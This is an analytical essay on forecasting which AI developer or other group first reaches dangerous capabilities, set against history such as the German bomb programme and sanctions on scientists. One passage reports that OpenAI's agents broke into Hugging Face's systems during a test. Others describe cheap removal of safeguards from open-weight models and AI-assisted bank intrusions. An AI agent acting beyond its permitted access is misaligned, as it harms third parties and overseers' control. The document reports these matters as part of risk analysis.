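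This makes following a different skill from leading. A company that can match any result in four months may be excellent at engineering and still never produce a new method, so its short lag is weak evidence that it will one day be first. Being first with one method is also weak evidence that a company will stay ahead. OpenAI was first with reasoning, but its advantage had mostly gone within half a year.

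Hiring star researchers may help a company copy its rivals more than it helps the company overtake them. When Meta hired researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic, it gained people who knew which approaches had worked there and, just as usefully, which had not. No published study measures how much time such hires save. If they mostly help a company catch up, teams of star researchers should get close to the leaders quickly and then stop gaining on them. Meta's first year fits that pattern well, but it is only one case.

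### When AI does more of the research

All these comparisons assume that people have the ideas. AI models now do a growing share of the work in AI research, and if they also start to make the decisions, a researcher's past successes could predict future ones less well. Ibrahim and Zaki's comparison of programmers before and after ChatGPT was too imprecise to show any such change, and it covered only software. A newer test covers AI research directly.

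Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, tried to measure research taste, meaning the ability to choose good problems, design experiments and draw the right conclusions from them. Their benchmark tests only the last two. It consists of eight problems, such as choosing which documents to train a small language model on. The person or model being tested decides which experiments to run, and the same separate AI programmer always writes the code and reports the results, so being a better programmer gives no advantage.

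Each attempt had 40 hours on a single H100 GPU. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, many of them from leading laboratories, and used the best human attempt at each problem as the standard. They compared how much computing time the expert and the model needed to reach the same score. If the expert took 20 hours and the model took 10, the model was twice as efficient.

Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempts. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The efficiency estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.15 to 4.37 times, because there were only eight problems and the results varied greatly between them. Opus 5.5 also refused to work on one problem, but excluding that problem for everyone made almost no difference.

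With 24 experts and eight problems, each problem had about three experts on average, so the model beat the best of a few people, not the best of 24. A researcher of Sutskever's standing might do much better. But the best of three attempts partly reflects luck, and Jaffe and Sherburn averaged the model's score over six attempts, so the model was held to a somewhat higher standard than a typical expert's score.

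The advantage also depends on having a clear score to aim at. On four of the problems, Jaffe and Sherburn repeated the test with an earlier model, Opus 5.0, without telling it how they would score the result. Its efficiency fell by about half, although with so few problems the drop could be due to chance. Models were worse than the experts at judging whether an improvement was real. The strongest experts first measured how much results varied between identical runs and ignored any gain smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated a run.

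Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model classify 540 of the models' final submissions, and it found no component that was new to the research literature in those or in the experts' submissions. About 72% of the experts' submissions combined existing methods, 20% adjusted a standard recipe, and 8% changed part of a known method. Forty hours on one chip may be too little for a person or a model to invent something, so the result can't show that people still have an advantage in originality.

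Because the measure is expressed in computing time, one can compare taste directly with chips. Being 2.3 times as efficient is like having a chip that is 2.3 times as fast. If a researcher could give a whole company that advantage, it would be worth a great deal to a company competing with equals, but it wouldn't come close to making up for the 14-fold difference between Colossus 2 and the site in Inner Mongolia. (This is only a rough comparison, since running more experiments at once is less useful than running each one faster.)

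How fast the models improve may matter more than how well they do now. Since December 2025, the efficiency of the best models on this test has doubled about every three months. If that continued and a rival's models were four months behind, the leader's would be about 2.5 times as efficient at choosing experiments. A lag that used to lose a company some customers would then slow its research too. The leader's advantage would come from its models instead of its staff, and would compound as Merton described. The trend may not last, though. The models' final scores, regardless of the computing time used, have doubled only about every 15 months, with no sign of recent acceleration.

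TasteVal does not cover choosing a problem, the part of research taste where a person's record seems most likely to remain useful. Anthropic has a separate test for this, in which models judge which of two proposals for safety research is better. Anthropic estimates that human researchers agree with the benchmark's answers 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5, the best model in the original test, agreed with them about 60% of the time, which is barely distinguishable from guessing because the test has only 92 pairs. Newer models may well do better. Even experienced researchers agreed with each other only slightly more often than chance until they had discussed the proposals, so it may be hard to know whose taste to trust, with or without AI.

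The proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows how hard it has become to divide credit between a researcher and an AI. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released the proof of this 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed on 20 November 2026. He had found it with Claude, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician outside Anthropic, also confirmed it with computer checks, described in his *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026),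 Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Alpöge as saying that he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

The theorem is undoubtedly proved, but a forecaster would want to know who is likely to prove the next one. If Alpöge's choice of approach was decisive, it makes sense to follow Alpöge. If almost any good number theorist could have chosen the same approach, it makes more sense to follow Claude, or whoever has access to its strongest version. One joint success is compatible with either explanation, as it would be for two scientists who only publish together. The many people who built Claude also have a claim to some of the credit, though histories of the Riemann hypothesis will name hardly any of them.

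But unlike a human partner, Claude can work with many people at once. Anthropic could give the same version, trained before the proof became public, to twenty other mathematicians and see how many find a proof. It could also run that version without guidance. Historians of science have never been able to repeat a discovery with one of the discoverers replaced, but repeating this one would mostly require paying for computing time.

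## Forecasting which group reaches a dangerous capability first

A dangerous capability is an AI system's ability to cause severe harm, such as by carrying out major cyberattacks or giving real help with biological weapons. A forecast of who will reach one first should start from each group's resources, then adjust for its results over several years. The presence of one famous researcher should usually change the forecast only a little. The answer also depends on how the forecaster defines the event, since in 2026 different groups came first under different definitions.

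### Defining the event

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on a simulated cyberattack called "The Last Ones". The model starts with access to a company's network and has to complete 32 steps to take it over. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

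OpenAI uses a different threshold. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) gives two ways for a model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. The model can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a goal. GPT-6 Astra was the first model OpenAI placed at this level.

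| Event | First developer | Date in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A model finishes "The Last Ones" at least once in ten attempts | Anthropic, with Mythos Preview | April |
| An open-weight model does the same | Moonshot, with Kimi K3 | July |
| OpenAI can't rule out that a model is at its Critical level | OpenAI, with Astra (unreleased) | 7 August |
| OpenAI places a model at its Critical level | OpenAI, with Astra | 1 September |

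OpenAI rates only its own models, so a rival's model could have reached the same threshold earlier without anyone announcing it. To compare companies, a forecaster needs a test that someone runs on all their models.

Testers can also disagree about the same model. OpenAI reports that Astra broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of a well-protected operating system. The security company Irregular found that Astra could consistently exploit serious flaws, but Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. The result of a bet on which model first defeats hardened targets could therefore depend on whose report is used to settle it.

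Passing a test once is a poor threshold because luck can decide it. A model that succeeds in 10% of attempts has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten. It would be better to forecast which developer will first have a model, released or not, that finishes "The Last Ones" in at least five of ten attempts in AISI's published tests, with a fixed limit on computing. Anthropic turned out to be first. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished six times out of ten, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished three times.

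The words "released or not" matter. OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out the Critical level for Astra, which was still in development. It released the model 27 days later. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards for a Critical model during development, whatever the plans for release. This makes sense because a model can do harm before anyone outside the company can use it. OpenAI's agents had already broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test that summer. But if internal models count, outsiders may not learn who was first until much later, or at all.

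The forecast should also name a particular version of the threshold, because companies revise the frameworks that define these thresholds. In May, OpenAI (2026) described its Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. By August, it was rewriting the framework, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). Anthropic has published nine versions of its equivalent since September 2023, five of them in the first seven months of 2026.

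Biological weapons are harder still, since nobody can safely test a model by having a team build one. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes a threshold that a model crosses if a well-funded team could use it to develop a new weapon, with the potential to kill on the scale of COVID-19, that would otherwise require recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. A model crosses another threshold, for AI research, if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is a plausible cause. Anthropic admits that it can't yet specify in detail which tests it will use to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, so forecasts about these thresholds are partly forecasts of Anthropic's judgement.

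### From resources to odds

Once the event is clear, the forecaster can list the groups with enough resources to try. For a capability that requires one of the best general models, the list currently starts with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. But general ability only roughly predicts a particular dangerous skill. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat leading American models in a test of front-end coding (building what users see on a website). In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by UK AISI and the US government's AI testing centre, Kimi K3 did not gain full control of the target in any of 41 tasks, while the strongest models did so in about 20.

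The next step is to estimate how many serious attempts, such as large training runs or new training methods, each group will make. Companies rarely publish these numbers, so a forecaster usually has to estimate them from computing power, even though a company that uses more of it on each run can do fewer runs.

The forecaster then needs each group's chance of success per attempt. If attempts are independent and the chances are small and steady, the probability that group *i* is first is

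*nᵢsᵢ* / (*n₁s₁* + *n₂s₂* + …),

where *n* is the number of attempts a group makes per month and *s* is the chance that each succeeds.

The Q-model can be used to estimate *s* only by analogy, because its figures come from physicists' citations and nobody has estimated them for AI developers. Suppose group A has a Q of 1.5, and group B has a Q of 1 but makes five times as many attempts. Suppose also that the logarithm of project luck has a variance of 0.93, as it does for the physicists. The table shows two thresholds, measured in standard deviations of that logarithm above B's average.

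| Bar | A's chance per attempt | B's chance per attempt | A's advantage per attempt | Chance that B is first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 (about 11 times B's typical result) | 1.9% | 0.6% | 3.0 times | 62% |
| 4 (about 47 times B's typical result) | 0.017% | 0.003% | 5.4 times | 48% |

Ability matters more for rarer feats. A's results are typically only 50% better than B's, but on each attempt A is three times as likely to clear the lower bar and more than five times as likely to clear the higher one. The advantage grows because the bell curve falls more steeply further from its center. With five attempts, B is more likely than A to clear the lower bar but slightly less likely to clear the higher one.

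A famous researcher would matter a lot if they could improve everything a group does. Raising B's Q by 10% would help it as much as making about a third more attempts at the lower bar, or about 50% more at the higher one. But the forecaster has to estimate Q, and the group's results over many projects are much stronger evidence than one member's most famous result, which may come from another company.

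Even a group's own record needs some correction for luck. If A's Q of 1.5 comes from only ten projects and groups differ as much as physicists do, the best estimate of its true Q is about 1.3. B's chance of being first then rises to about 70% at the lower bar and 60% at the higher one. (These sums treat the corrected estimate as exact.)

A forecast should also assign some probability to groups that nobody is watching. Suppose there are ten small groups, each with B's ability but a fifth as many attempts as A. Each would have only a 2% chance of being first to reach the lower bar, but there would be a 20% chance that one of the ten is first.

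### What the race leaves out

The calculation's least realistic assumption is that attempts are independent. A company's projects rely on the same staff, computers and beliefs about what will work, so they can all fail for the same reason. If B's five attempts always succeeded or failed together, they would count as one attempt, and B's chance of reaching the lower bar first would fall from 62% to 25%.

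The model also leaves out learning. If a group learns something from every failure, the group that makes more attempts will usually improve faster, which favours B. If groups learn mostly by studying a few experiments carefully, A may improve just as fast.

Groups also learn from each other, and published methods or departing employees can lower the bar for everyone at once. Suppose A makes one attempt a month and B makes five. At the lower bar, one of them would succeed after about 20 months on average, and the other would follow within a month in about 2% of cases. But Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both came out in April 2026, and each finished AISI's simulation in three of ten attempts. One near tie is weak evidence, but it suggests that the two companies benefited from the same advances rather than from separate strokes of luck.

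At the higher bar, the same two groups would need about 250 years on average. Anyone who expects such a rare feat soon must also expect many more attempts or a bar that falls quickly. If the bar is falling, which group reaches it first may depend mostly on small differences in timing.

### The German atomic bomb

The German atomic bomb programme is the best-known case of a rival being feared because of its scientists. In Berlin in December 1938, the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found evidence that uranium atoms could split. Germany also had Werner Heisenberg, a founder of quantum mechanics and perhaps the greatest physicist still working there. By 1942 he was the programme's leading theorist.

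However, the early warnings didn't depend on either man's record. Albert Einstein's letter to President Roosevelt in August 1939, mostly the work of Leo Szilard, mentions neither of them. It cites signs that Germany was interested in uranium and had access to it. Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had taken over, and the son of a senior German official worked at a Berlin institute where scientists were studying uranium.

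Heisenberg became more important to the Allies as the war went on, partly because several refugee physicists knew him well. In October 1942, Victor Weisskopf wrote to Robert Oppenheimer suggesting that the Allies kidnap Heisenberg during a visit to Switzerland. In December 1944, American intelligence sent Moe Berg, a former baseball player, to hear Heisenberg lecture in Zurich. Berg carried a pistol and had orders to shoot him if the lecture showed that Germany was close to a bomb, but Berg decided that it didn't.

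The Allies already had strong evidence by then. The Alsos mission, whose scientific head was the physicist Samuel Goudsmit, followed the Allied armies to find out what the Germans had achieved. In late 1944, it found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany had no bomb and wasn't close to building one. In April 1945, the mission reached Haigerloch, where Heisenberg's group had hung 664 uranium cubes in heavy water in a cellar under a church. The reactor had never sustained a chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago had achieved in December 1942. Hahn had spent most of the war studying the products of fission, not designing a weapon.

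A forecast based on resources would have been more accurate, but only later in the war. In 1940 Germany had a strong chemical industry, a head start in organised research and, after its conquests, Belgian uranium and Norwegian heavy water. Neither Britain nor the United States had a large programme yet, so a careful forecaster would have taken the German threat seriously. By 1943 the American economy was roughly three times the size of Germany's, and Germany was fighting on several fronts. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, around a thousand times as much as the German programme.

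That money also paid for more independent attempts. The Americans built plants to enrich uranium in three ways and reactors to make plutonium, so the failure of one method wouldn't have ended the project. The Germans relied on scarce heavy water for their reactors instead of the graphite Fermi used, partly because a measurement by Walther Bothe, a future Nobel laureate, had made graphite look unsuitable.

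But outsiders couldn't tell from Germany's resources how it had decided to use them. In 1942 its army concluded that a bomb would come too late to affect the war, and research continued on a small scale. The physicist Rudolf Peierls looked for signs of such decisions by checking the published lecture lists of German universities. Most physicists were still teaching their usual courses, which suggested there was no crash programme. Their current work was better evidence of Germany's plans than Heisenberg's 1925 breakthrough in quantum mechanics.

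The Allies had good reason to prepare for a German bomb even if they thought it unlikely, because the consequences of being wrong were so severe. But they mistakenly treated Heisenberg's long and excellent record in theoretical physics as evidence that Germany could complete an enormous industrial project, which required a different kind of work.

### How forecasts of AI have fared

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what happened. He included his own forecasts, which were more optimistic than most.

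| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time, by the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
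| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, by the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem | About 2054 (AI researchers) | September 2026 |

Superforecasters, who have the best records of predicting world events, and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were closest, and only slightly too optimistic. What they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months.

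Superforecasters had earned their reputation mostly in geopolitics, so this is another case where a strong record carried over poorly to a different task. Company leaders may have known more, because they could see models before release. But they also had commercial reasons to predict fast progress, and anyone who always predicts fast progress will look accurate when progress is fast. Eighteen months is too short to tell whether they were better informed or just consistently optimistic.

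Todd's explanation of his forecasting errors shows how a sensible rule can fail. AI had started to improve faster in 2024, and he wasn't sure whether that would last, so many of his forecasts fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. A forecaster should treat a scientist's unusually good year the same way, because much of the improvement may be luck. But AI's faster trend continued, so giving weight to the old trend made his forecasts less accurate.

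AISI's estimates of progress in cyberattacks changed just as quickly. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of tasks that models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had lowered that estimate to 4.7 months. Task length would grow about 2.8-fold in a year at the first rate and almost sixfold at the second. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends. AISI warns that this evidence doesn't show when AI will reach any particular threshold.

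These forecasts are about when AI will improve. Forecasts of which company will lead are rarer. The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, was among the most accurate on the pace of progress. Todd reports that events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as it described. But *AI 2027* uses a fictional leading company, "OpenBrain", to avoid singling out a real one, and puts its rivals three to nine months behind. People have also bet on prediction markets about which company would have the best model at the end of a month, usually judged by a leaderboard where users vote for the answer they prefer. Those votes are weak evidence of which company's model could break into a hospital's computers.

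The timing of a capability still affects who is likely to reach it first. If it is two months away, the group with the strongest unreleased model is the clear favourite. If it is three years away, the current ranking matters much less than money, computing power and the ability to keep good staff. Forecasters who thought a capability was years away when it was only months away would have given too little weight to the companies already in front.

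### Groups that need no breakthrough

A criminal gang doesn't need to invent anything if it can download a model that somebody else has trained. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, open-weight models lagged the frontier in cybersecurity by six to ten months through most of 2025, then by four to seven months. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, trailed by four months on short tasks and by nearly seven on long simulated attacks. CAISI, the American testing centre, also judged its cyber ability similar to that of a closed model released four months earlier.

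AISI cautioned that these results came before any open-weight model had matched the large jump made by Mythos Preview. Z.ai's next model may have matched it. The company delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In September, an American developer reported that Z.ai's newest model could build complete attacks about as well as Mythos Preview, released five months earlier. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) cites this finding in a report on Chinese models.

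The developer of an open-weight model can't withdraw it or monitor how people use it. The committee's report says that removing a model's safeguards costs only a few thousand dollars in computing. It also describes break-ins at several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October 2026. According to public reports, the attacker didn't need the world's best model and used a free hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model.

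Cheap models also allow more attempts. In AISI's tests, one run of a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so one Claude run cost as much as about 71 DeepSeek runs. DeepSeek's model didn't get as far on average, but an attacker may need to succeed only once. If each run independently had a 2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 71 runs would be 76%. Real networks are harder to attack this way, because a failed attempt can alert the defenders and make the next one less likely to work. An attacker can partly avoid this by trying a different target each time.

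Some developers also copy closed models by distillation, which means training their own models on the closed models' answers. The House committee says federal investigations found major Chinese developers using fraudulent accounts and networks of intermediaries to collect answers from American models. But a copy may lack some of the original's skills. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that White House science adviser Michael Kratsios had accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models, and suggests this might help explain why Kimi K3 was so much weaker at cyberattacks than at other tasks. That is plausible, since American companies restrict their models' answers about hacking, but Moonshot may instead have trained its model less for this kind of work.

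Stealing a model's weights avoids that problem, because the thief gets everything the model can do. If the stolen model was still in development, the thief could have a capability before the public knows it exists. Theft also requires different skills from research. A government with excellent hackers and no notable AI scientists would rank near the bottom by past breakthroughs, but it could be the second group to have the model.

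## Rules and measures aimed at key individuals

Governments have recruited scientists, stopped them from travelling, frozen their assets and killed them, usually because they believed a project depended on those particular scientists. The Q-model suggests that a short list of scientists chosen by their past work would miss most future breakthroughs. Rules for people who control or have access to a dangerous system have a firmer basis because they don't require predicting who will be inventive.

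### Recruiting scientists or giving them other work

After the Second World War, the United States recruited about 1,600 German scientists, engineers and technicians under Operation Paperclip, including Wernher von Braun, who had led the development of the V-2 rocket. The Soviet Union took more than 2,000 German specialists in October 1946, but most of the leading rocket engineers had already gone to the Americans. The Soviet Union still launched the first satellite, in October 1957, under a Soviet engineer, Sergei Korolev.

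Operation Paperclip gave the United States an excellent rocket team, but the Soviet Union still put the first satellite into orbit. Von Braun's team might have been first if the US government had let it try. The government had chosen a Navy project and turned to von Braun only after the Soviet launch. His team put a satellite into orbit 84 days after getting permission, and he later led the development of the Saturn V moon rocket.

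It also involved moral compromise. Von Braun had belonged to the SS, and thousands of concentration camp prisoners had died building his rockets. American officials played down the wartime records of some recruits. Arthur Rudolph, who managed the Saturn V programme, left the United States in 1984 and gave up his citizenship to avoid a court case over forced labour.

When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, thousands of weapons scientists faced unemployment, and American officials worried that some would sell their skills abroad. Western governments responded by paying for civilian research, partly through the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1992, so that the scientists had less reason to sell what they knew (Agahi, 2026, *You can destroy a facility. What about knowledge?*).

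Some evidence suggests that this worked. Ball and Gerber surveyed 602 Russian scientists and reported in 2005 that about a fifth would consider working in countries such as Iran or North Korea. Those with Western grants were less likely to say so. But the grants weren't assigned at random, and people who say they would consider a job may never take it. Finding the right people was also difficult. In 2007, US government auditors reviewed a sample of projects in a related programme and found that more than half of the scientists claimed no experience with weapons of mass destruction.

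Scientists could turn these offers down, so they raise fewer moral objections than the other measures here. The programme also didn't depend on guessing who would make the next discovery, because the worry was about what people already knew.

### Limits on assistance and travel

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted the help that "US persons", including citizens and permanent residents, could give to advanced chip production in China. The China Project's *Your phones and cars aren’t going to work the same* (2022) called this part of the rules unprecedented. Evertiq's *The impact of US sanctions on the Chinese semiconductor landscape* gives an estimate of 43 Americans in top executive posts at 16 listed Chinese chip companies.

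The rule applies to people based on their legal status and activities, not their scientific record. *Restrictions on specific activities of “U.S. persons”*, in the Code of Federal Regulations as in force in August 2026, covers people who authorise or deliver restricted shipments for advanced chip production, or who service the equipment. It exempts clerical work and most Americans employed by companies based in the United States or certain allied countries. Officials normally presume they will refuse a licence if the customer is a Chinese company.

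Early accounts of the rule's effect conflicted. Semiconductor Digest published a market-research firm's claim that American workers had withdrawn in large numbers, but The China Project denied that the rule had forced every American in the Chinese industry to resign.

At Advanced Micro-Fabrication Equipment (AMEC), a Chinese maker of chip tools, two US citizens gave up their core technical roles but stayed at the company, according to Shen in the South China Morning Post. That reduced the core technical staff from nine to seven. AMEC said the change wouldn't harm its ability to innovate, according to *Two execs of China-based chipmaking tools producer resign to meet U.S. requirements* in Tom's Hardware. AMEC listed its founder, Gerald Yin, as a US citizen in its 2022 annual report and as a Chinese national in its 2024 report, according to zhangxinyue (2025).

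AMEC's sales roughly doubled between 2022 and 2024. But American export controls also pushed Chinese chipmakers to buy more tools at home, so the company could have lost some technical ability and still grown.

Gordon (2022) wrote that the rule could affect hundreds of Chinese-American executives and perhaps make them choose between their citizenship and their jobs.

China has come closer to choosing people by their importance. In May 2026, ThePrint's *China tightens overseas travel curbs on AI talent* (2026) carried a Bloomberg report that some founders, researchers and executives at private AI companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, needed official approval to travel abroad. Officials were adding people to the restrictions based on how critical they seemed to the country, not just on their seniority or employer. By September, according to Newtalk's *怕都跑去美國？* (2026), the limits also covered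 the spouses and children of some executives. The limits weren't a blanket ban, but officials planned to add more people.

Nobody has measured whether these limits keep secrets in China. The limits may also drive people out, because an ambitious engineer can avoid them by going abroad before becoming important enough to be on the list. A further objection concerns new exit rules that took effect in September, which let officials stop citizens from leaving if they break technology export rules in a way that might endanger industrial or technological security. The political scientist Chong Ja Ian told AFP that officials can define such terms vaguely and adjust them easily (*China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'*, 2026).

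The United States tried both to keep the engineer Qian Xuesen in the country and to push him out. Qian had helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California, but he lost his security clearance in 1950 over alleged Communist links. For the next five years the government kept him from leaving, partly so that his knowledge would go out of date. He went to China in 1955 and led its missile development. The government had correctly judged him an exceptional engineer, but its treatment of him helped a rival country.

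Refusing visas has the same weakness. It can keep a spy out of a laboratory, but it can also leave a gifted researcher working for a competitor.

Companies have their own restrictions, such as non-compete terms, which bar people from joining a rival for a set period. Michigan accidentally made non-competes enforceable in 1985, and its inventors then changed employers less often than inventors in comparable states, though some moved to states where courts wouldn't enforce non-competes. In AI, these terms can also outlast the secrets they protect. If rivals match a new method within about half a year, a one-year non-compete still keeps a researcher from joining them for months after the secret has lost its value.

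### Sanctions and killings

Sanctions on a named person usually freeze their assets and restrict their travel. In 2007 the UN Security Council sanctioned Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, a leading figure in Iran's nuclear programme, who continued his work until assassins killed him in November 2020. Sanctions do little direct harm to a scientist who works for the state, keeps no money abroad and rarely travels. They may do more by deterring foreign suppliers and colleagues from helping, but that effect is hard to measure.

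Sanctions can also be unfair, since governments can impose them without holding a trial or disclosing much evidence. In 2008 the European Union's highest court annulled sanctions on Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, partly because he had not been given a proper chance to answer the case against him.

The killing of Fakhrizadeh didn't stop Iran's programme either. Agahi notes that parliament then passed a law requiring the government to enrich uranium to 20%, use more advanced centrifuges and reduce some international monitoring if Iran didn't get relief from sanctions. The killing may not have been the only reason for the law, but it evidently didn't discourage Iran's leaders.

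In June 2025, as Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites, Israel reportedly killed at least 14 Iranian nuclear scientists. Joshua Zarka, Israel's ambassador to France, argued that losing senior scientists would seriously damage Iran's ability to rebuild. Other experts said Iran had more people who could continue the work, though replacing the most experienced would take time.

More than a year later, after new strikes in 2026, Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) reported that Iran's sites were badly damaged, but that the country might still have enough highly enriched uranium for up to ten bombs after further processing. Former intelligence and security officials told Ynet that Iran also still had the necessary expertise (*There's no single component that, if destroyed, would make Iran's nuclear program disappear*,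 2026). That November, Ephraim Asculai told Cohen, for *The threat from Isfahan* (2026), that he thought the strikes had delayed the programme significantly but left Iran the means to rebuild it. These accounts don't show how much of the delay the killings caused, because the bombing happened at the same time.

Iraq's "supergun" is a better example of a project that depended on one person. Gerald Bull, a Canadian engineer, was designing an enormous cannon for Iraq when somebody shot him dead in Brussels in March 1990. Iraq never finished it. But British customs officers seized parts of the barrel about three weeks after his death, so even here it isn't certain that the killing stopped the project.

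The law of war forbids attacks on civilians unless they take a direct part in hostilities, and weapons research generally doesn't qualify as direct participation. When the International Committee of the Red Cross set out this view in 2009, it recorded some experts' doubts about extreme cases, such as nuclear scientists in the Second World War whose expertise might have decided the outcome. Such an exception would depend on predicting that one person would be decisive, and the Allies' fear of Heisenberg shows how badly such a prediction can go wrong. Outside an armed conflict, human rights law allows a state to kill only to prevent an immediate threat to life, and a scientist driving home doesn't pose one.

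### How many breakthroughs a list would miss

A government that knew every scientist's true Q could list those most likely to make breakthroughs. If all scientists write equally many papers and a breakthrough is a paper in the top 1% by citations, Sinatra and colleagues' variances (0.21 for log Q and 0.93 for the log of project luck) are enough to calculate how many breakthroughs the listed scientists would make.

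1. The logarithm of a paper's impact has a standard deviation of √(0.21 + 0.93), or about 1.07. A top-1% paper is at least 2.33 standard deviations above average, which is 2.48 in logarithms.
2. Scientists in the top 1% by Q are on average 2.67 standard deviations above the mean. This gives their papers a head start of 2.67 × √0.21, or about 1.22.
3. Luck has to supply the remaining 1.26, which is about 1.3 times luck's standard deviation of 0.96. That happens for a little under 10% of their papers.
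4. These scientists write 1% of all papers, so their breakthroughs make up about 0.1% of all papers. That is a tenth of all breakthroughs.

The top 10% of scientists have an average head start of about 0.80. About 4.4% of their papers are breakthroughs, and these make up 44% of all breakthroughs.

The table shows the share of future breakthroughs that each list would cover. A real list would cover a smaller share, because officials would have to estimate Q from past papers.

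| How officials rank the scientists | Top 1% on the list | Top 10% on the list |
|---|---|---|
| True Q | 10% | 44% |
| Record of 20 papers | 8% | 40% |
| Record of 5 papers | 6% | 32% |
| One paper | 3% | 21% |

A short list of names picked at random would cover 1% of the breakthroughs, and a long one would cover 10%. Basing the lists on a single paper would raise those shares to 3% and 21%, so both lists would still miss most of the breakthroughs.

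Some assumptions make lists look worse than they might be. Some scientists publish far more than others, so a list that also took productivity into account would cover more breakthroughs. If breakthroughs are defined as the top 0.1% of papers, the top 1% of scientists by true Q would write about 17% of them. If Q accounts for 46% of the variation, as Janosov and colleagues estimated for physics, the two lists based on true Q would cover about 25% and 75% of top-1% papers, so people outside the short list would still write about three quarters of them.

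Rules covering the researchers who make a tenth of a field's breakthroughs wouldn't delay a dangerous one by much. Suppose a field has 50,000 researchers and will take two years on average to make a particular dangerous breakthrough, which could come from anyone's next project. If a government stopped the best 500, who make a tenth of the breakthroughs, from working and nobody replaced them, the average wait would rise from 24 months to about 27 (24/0.9). Stopping the best 5,000 would raise it to about 43 months, but would shut down much of the field's best work.

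### When a few people are hard to replace

The calculation treats a breakthrough as a chance event that could happen to many people. The strongest argument for targeting individuals is that some projects need skills that only a few people have and that others can't learn from documents. Such skills are tacit knowledge, which people gain through practice and can't fully put into words.

The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi used the idea in 1995 to argue that the world could partly "uninvent" nuclear weapons. If laboratories stopped designing them and the experienced designers retired without training successors, later designers would have to rediscover much of what had been lost. In a summary for The Independent, they describe how physicists at first expected the atomic bomb to be easy to design once they had the material. Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed it, eventually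 needed several thousand staff.

Dennis reports in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* that even at the height of the Cold War, the United States had only about 50 fully experienced weapon designers, and that it took roughly ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into one. When the government opened a second weapons laboratory at Livermore in 1952, its designers had access to all the written knowledge from Los Alamos. Their first two tests still failed, partly because they were trying new designs. One of the explosions did not knock down the tower that held the device.

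If a country lost ten of 50 such designers, it might need a decade to replace them fully. A single institution can also suffer lasting damage, as did the German university departments that never recovered from losing their stars.

But a lack of tacit knowledge usually slows a project without stopping it. Soviet scientists had documents from Klaus Fuchs, a spy at Los Alamos, but still had to work out many of the methods themselves. They tested a bomb after four years, only slightly longer than the Americans had taken. In the 1960s, according to Nautilus, Livermore asked three young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public information. They produced a credible design, though designing a weapon on paper is much easier than building one.

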